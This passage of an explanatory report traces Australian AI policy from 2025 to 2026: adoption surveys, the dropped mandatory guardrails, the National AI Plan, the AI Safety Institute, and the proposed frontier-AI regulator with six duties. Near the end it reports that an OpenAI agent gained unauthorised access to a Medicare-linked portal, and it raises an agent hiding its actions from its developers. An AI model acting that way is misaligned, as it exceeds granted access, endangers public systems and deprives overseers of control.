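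Fifth Quadrant later put the Index online as a self-assessment tool. Its *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reported results from nearly 250 organisations that had chosen to use the tool. Their mean score was 44, and Fifth Quadrant took its closeness to the 2025 survey's 43 as a sign that the figure fairly represented the country. But larger shares of the tool's users were Emerging (31%, against 17% in the survey) and Leading (21%, against 12%).

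| Practice in place | 2024 survey | 2025 survey | Users of the online tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged business leaders on responsible AI | 25% | 28% | 53% |
| AI risk or governance committee | 26% | 33% | 45% |
| Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 35% | 41% | 32% |
| Recourse for members of the public harmed by AI | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| Oversight designed for self-learning or autonomous systems | 23% | 23% | 17% |

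Only the rise in committees between the two surveys is too large to be easily explained by chance in samples of this size. Recourse and specialised oversight did not change. The users of the online tool are a different group, so the last column does not measure change over time. It does fit the same pattern, in which organisations set up committees more readily than they build safeguards for when a system goes wrong.

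### Small firms and the AI adoption tracker

The Index leaves out businesses with fewer than 20 employees, which are among the main readers of Foundations. NAIC's AI adoption tracker has no such minimum. For the tracker, Fifth Quadrant surveys at least 400 owners and decision-makers in small and medium firms each month, and weights the answers by industry, state and size. Respondents describe their stage of AI adoption, and the headline figure counts any level of use, from one-off experiments to AI across the business.

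Saadeldin (2026), in *AI adoption insights*, put the figure for February 2026 at 44%. The average for December to February was 43%, down from 45% in the previous three months, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among firms with no plans to adopt AI, about 65% distrusted its decisions or wanted to keep control, and 54% saw no relevance to their business.

Other surveys differ on how many firms use AI. NAB's *Beyond the Hype* (2026) put active users at around 40% of small and medium firms. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, based on nearly 7,000 businesses, found only 12% overall and 11% among small and micro businesses. The bureau asked about an earlier period, the financial year ending in June 2025, and may have reached more firms with little interest in technology. Even so, the difference is large enough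 that the tracker is a better guide to trends than to the number of users.

According to the tracker, about half of the firms using AI check its output before it affects customers, which was the most common safeguard. Far fewer tell customers that they use AI or give them a formal way to raise concerns, Saadeldin wrote. Both practices are among the starting actions in Foundations, but firms gave these answers only a few months after its release, and there are no earlier figures to compare them with.

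### Whether voluntary guidance changes behaviour

The 2025 Index comes closest to testing the Standard. About a third of organisations said they had it in place. The share was well over half in the Leading group and a fifth or less in the Emerging group. Fifth Quadrant presented this as evidence that standards drive good practice. But good practice could just as easily lead companies to adopt the Standard, since a company that already has a governance committee and a compliance team is more likely to adopt a government standard.

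Among organisations with any AI standard or guideline, including one they wrote themselves, 52% said it had improved efficiency and lowered risk. But while 94% of all respondents had a standard or guideline, only 25% had given anyone clearly defined responsibility for using AI responsibly, so adopting a standard is evidently much easier than following it.

Any improvement by early 2025 is also hard to credit to the Standard, because the government had not yet dropped the mandatory guardrails and some firms may have been preparing for a law. Neither survey tests the effect of the Guidance, because both took place before it existed.

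All of these figures are also self-reported. Nobody checked that a committee met or a test took place, and respondents were often responsible for the AI strategy they described. The surveys have no comparison group either, so they cannot separate the effect of NAIC's advice from the effects of growing experience, pressure from customers or existing law. A better test would follow similar firms over time, give only some of them help with the Guidance at first, and inspect their AI registers and test records instead of asking whether they have them. NAIC could run such a test through the AI Adopt centres.

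## From dropping mandatory guardrails to promising new binding rules (2025 to 2026)

The mandatory guardrails gained support in Parliament less than two months after the consultation on them closed. In November 2024 the Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence published its final report, with 13 recommendations. The main one was a new law to regulate high-risk uses of AI across the economy, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The committee wanted the law to list particular high-risk uses but not be limited to them, and to treat general-purpose models as high-risk.

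The committee's members disagreed about how far its recommendations should go. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds, speaking for the opposition Coalition, called AI governance one of the century's greatest policy challenges. But they wanted a policy that protected national security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without Australia missing the opportunities AI offers, including for jobs. Other members wanted to go further than the majority, and AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’* reported that the independent senator David Pocock was among those who issued extra proposals.

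Unions backed the committee. FST's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations* reported that the Finance Sector Union supported an economy-wide law for high-risk AI. The Australian Council of Trade Unions had wanted legislated protections and a regulator with real powers since 2024, according to its *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*. Before the May 2025 election, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety organised an open letter calling for an AI safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails.

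### The Productivity Commission's case for waiting

In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, recommended that the government pause work on the mandatory guardrails. The recommendation appeared in an interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, which estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years.

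The commission argued that many of the harms people fear from AI, such as fraud and discrimination, are already illegal whatever tool is used. It said the government should therefore finish reviewing existing laws to find any gaps in how they cover AI. The government should first try to close a gap with a technology-neutral law, meaning one that applies to an act regardless of the technology involved, and pass an AI-specific law only as a last resort.

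This would spare businesses a second set of rules for conduct that the law already covers. But existing law mostly works after the harm is done, and often only if someone complains. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved. The industry department also conceded in its 2024 proposals paper that many existing laws do not apply to the companies that develop AI. The commission's approach allows Parliament to fix that, but only after a review has confirmed the gap.

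The two sides differed most over the burden of proof. The commission's approach requires someone to show that the law is failing before Parliament adds to it, whereas the mandatory guardrails would have required the organisation behind a high-risk system to show that it met the rules before it went on the market.

### The National AI Plan

The government sided with the commission in the National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, made existing law the foundation for dealing with AI and left each regulator in charge of its own field. It contained no commitment to the mandatory guardrails.

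In support, the government cited a Treasury review that found consumers have the same protections when they buy AI products as when they buy anything else. The government promised changes where it saw a particular problem, including restrictions on apps that create fake nude images and an update to privacy law. It also ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have let AI companies copy Australian works without permission.

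The plan relied heavily on NAIC for everything beyond the law. Its main examples of support for responsible business use were NAIC's Guidance for AI Adoption and NAIC's guide to labelling AI-generated content. The government wrote that uncertainty about legal liability was slowing businesses down, and proposed to explain how existing laws apply. This would help careful firms but add no new legal duties. The government also wrote that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

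In Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*, Professor Davis said that most Australians did not know how often algorithms shaped their prices, loans and services. Davis thought this lack of awareness made the plan's consumer protections essential, but it is also a reason to doubt that they are enough.

### The AI Safety Institute and NAIC

On 25 November 2025, a week before the plan, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced a new institute to test advanced AI and advise the government on its risks (*Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that.

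NAIC advises businesses and charities on using AI. The AI Safety Institute studies what the most capable models can do, how companies build and train them, and what harm they cause in use, and it passes its findings to ministers and regulators. If a retailer wants to put a chatbot on its website, NAIC's guidance covers how to test it and whom to put in charge, while the institute might test the underlying model for dangerous abilities. If the chatbot then misleads customers, the consumer regulator can take the retailer to court.

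Ayres and Charlton said the institute would be able to "ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like enforcement, but the government later wrote that it "will not be a regulator". The institute can tell a regulator that a company appears to be breaking the law, but it leaves enforcement to the regulator, which can act only if a law covers the problem.

By July 2026 the institute had begun testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Rowland, Wells and colleagues said in *AI Consumer safety priorities* that the institute had also set up research partnerships with CSIRO and finished a project with the Gradient Institute on risks that arise when several AI agents interact.

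### The reply to the Senate committee

The Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the final report. It grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say whether it accepted the one for an economy-wide law. It restated the approach of the National AI Plan and listed reviews and reforms already under way in privacy, healthcare, online safety and other fields.

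The government promised to keep talking with unions and employers about AI and work. It cited an official study that found only 4% of workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation and projected no major effects on employment for at least a decade. The study based these findings on the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so it is weak evidence about how AI could affect jobs in 2026.

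The reply gave NAIC a larger part in training. NAIC and a public technical college in New South Wales were offering one million free places in a short online course based on the Guidance. The government did not say how many people had taken a place.

### The turn in July 2026

The first sign of a change came on 10 July, when Charlton indicated the government was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement. According to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a news summary on the website of an independent member of parliament, Charlton distinguished the everyday harms of AI from the risks of frontier models.

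Five days later, in the speech *AI in Australia's interests* at the University of Sydney, Prime Minister Albanese said the government would create Australian Standards for AI, which would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". He also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the design of the standards. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the announcement "a significant policy pivot".

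It was a pivot towards binding rules, but the rules were mostly about data centres and copyright. Large new data centres would have to:

- pay for new power supply and their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid;
- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out;
- use as little water as possible and pay for any extra water infrastructure.

Artists, writers and journalists would control whether AI companies could train on their work, and at what price. In *AI in Australia's interests*, the media release that accompanied the speech, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said little about the safety of AI models themselves and promised a list of consumer safety priorities within weeks. They expected Parliament to legislate the standards in early 2027.

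Albanese's main argument was that Australia has the bargaining power to set terms for AI companies if it acts before they build. The companies need land, energy and computing power, and Australia can offer plenty of the first two. Albanese compared this with social media, which governments began to restrict years after they understood the risks. The argument is strong for data centres, which companies have to build somewhere, but weaker for model safety, because a company can train a model in another country and sell access to it in Australia.

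In the speech, Albanese also kept part of the Productivity Commission's reasoning. He said trying to legislate for every possible risk could drive investment away, and he wanted rules flexible enough to change with the technology.

The new Office of AI also meant that NAIC was no longer in the same department as the people in charge of designing binding rules. The prime minister's department was now coordinating that work, although the office was to work closely with Ayres and Charlton.

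### The consumer safety priorities

On 20 July six ministers published the promised list. Rowland and colleagues set out five priorities:

- a "digital duty of care", a law that would make AI companies design their products to be safe and deal with likely harms in advance;
- consultation on a second round of privacy reform;
- talks on AI safety at work, through a forum of government, unions and employers;
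- a study of options in consumer law for problems such as surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses a customer's data to set that customer's price;
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

The duty of care was the only firm promise of a new law, and the government had made it before its April reply. The privacy reform and the framework for automated decisions had already appeared in that reply. The ministers described the list as a way to speed up existing work. Fraser (2026), an academic writing for the ADM+S research centre, welcomed the "renewed energy" around AI governance but had reservations about the ministers' messaging.

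The list brought attention back to people who use AI or are affected by its decisions, who had barely featured in the rules for data centres. If the government carries out all five items, they will cover part of what the mandatory guardrails would have covered, through several laws instead of one.

### From a security breach to a proposed regulator

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its AI agents had gained unauthorised access in June to a statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a rapid review, and a parliamentary committee already examining AI also took up the incident.

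Parliament had created that committee, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in August, with members from both major parties. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) described the early advice the committee sent to Albanese in October. The committee wanted independent experts to work inside the leading AI companies and report on safety. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

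The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the government was accused of vetting the letter before the committee sent it, and that one senator was worried about interference.

On 10 November Albanese announced that the law creating the Australian Standards for AI would also set up a safety regulator. The regulator would enforce six duties on frontier AI companies, which So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, listed from a report in the *Australian Financial Review*. A company would have to:

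- maintain security controls at every stage, from developing a model to running it;
- identify and reduce the major risks of its models;
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents;
- let independent assessors evaluate its models;
- publish a safety and security framework and keep it up to date;
- adapt as the standards change with the technology.

Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) added that companies would have to report incidents quickly and that the regulator could impose significant penalties. According to So, the government "has established" the regulator, but it cannot exist until Parliament passes the law, which Parliament has not done. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date for introducing the law.

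The same day, the government released the rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider making companies report both cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what an AI system's developers intended. The duty in So's list mentions only cybersecurity incidents, but an AI agent that hides its actions from its developer may be dangerous without having broken into anything. Another recommendation was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

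The six duties also cover less than the joint committee advised in October. They include independent evaluation, but not experts based inside the companies or early access for security agencies.

OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. The ACTU welcomed the regulator and argued that companies should not be allowed to train frontier models in Australia without such protections. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but told the *Australian Financial Review* that the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain. Arabia wanted to attract computing facilities for AI training and named copyright licensing as the main barrier.

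That puts two of the government's aims in conflict. If Arabia is right, Australia needs AI companies to train models there before it can influence them, but the copyright protections Albanese promised in July may encourage them to train elsewhere. The regulator would still have some power over companies that train abroad, since the duties would apply to any frontier company operating in Australia.

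### The joint committee's final report

The joint committee published its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee supported a safety regulator and proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It wanted AI companies to pay creators for training on their work, with penalties for those that did not comply. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee also conditionally supported training frontier models in Australia and wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use.

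Several recommendations concerned the organisations that NAIC serves. The committee found that small and medium firms wanted to use AI more but lacked the money and staff. It proposed programs and awareness campaigns to show them how AI could help, which is close to what NAIC already does. The committee had also heard that workers often feel managers impose AI on them. It wanted the government to encourage employers to consult staff before introducing new tools, but this consultation would remain voluntary, as it is in NAIC's guidance.

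### Who the new duties would leave out

The government defines frontier AI companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models. The mandatory guardrails it proposed in 2024 would have covered a much larger group, because they applied to high-risk uses in any industry and to all general-purpose models. The table applies both proposals to some typical cases.

| Organisation | 2024 proposal | November 2026 proposal |
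|---|---|---|
| A company that trains one of the most advanced models | Covered | Covered |
| A company that trains a smaller general-purpose model | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A firm that builds recruitment software on another company's model | Covered, as a high-risk use | Not covered |
| An employer that uses the software to reject applicants | Covered, as a high-risk use | Not covered |
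| A shop whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The narrower scope lets a regulator watch a few large companies closely, and those companies can afford to comply. It also addresses the complaint from 2024 that rules for general-purpose models might apply to every harmless chatbot built on one.

But evaluating a frontier model would do little to protect the job applicant in the table, because a model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still produce unfair results when an employer uses it to rank candidates. The employer would have to obey discrimination and privacy law, as it does now, while testing the software for bias beforehand would remain voluntary under NAIC's Guidance.

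Groups such as Science and Technology Australia, which represents scientists and technologists, therefore still want binding rules for high-risk uses across the economy. The ACTU also wants workers' rights to cover how employers use AI. It pointed out that on the day of Albanese's announcement, the airline Qantas said it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it sped up its use of AI. None of the six duties covers such a decision. The government's answer so far is the workplace forum on its July list, which cannot make rules.
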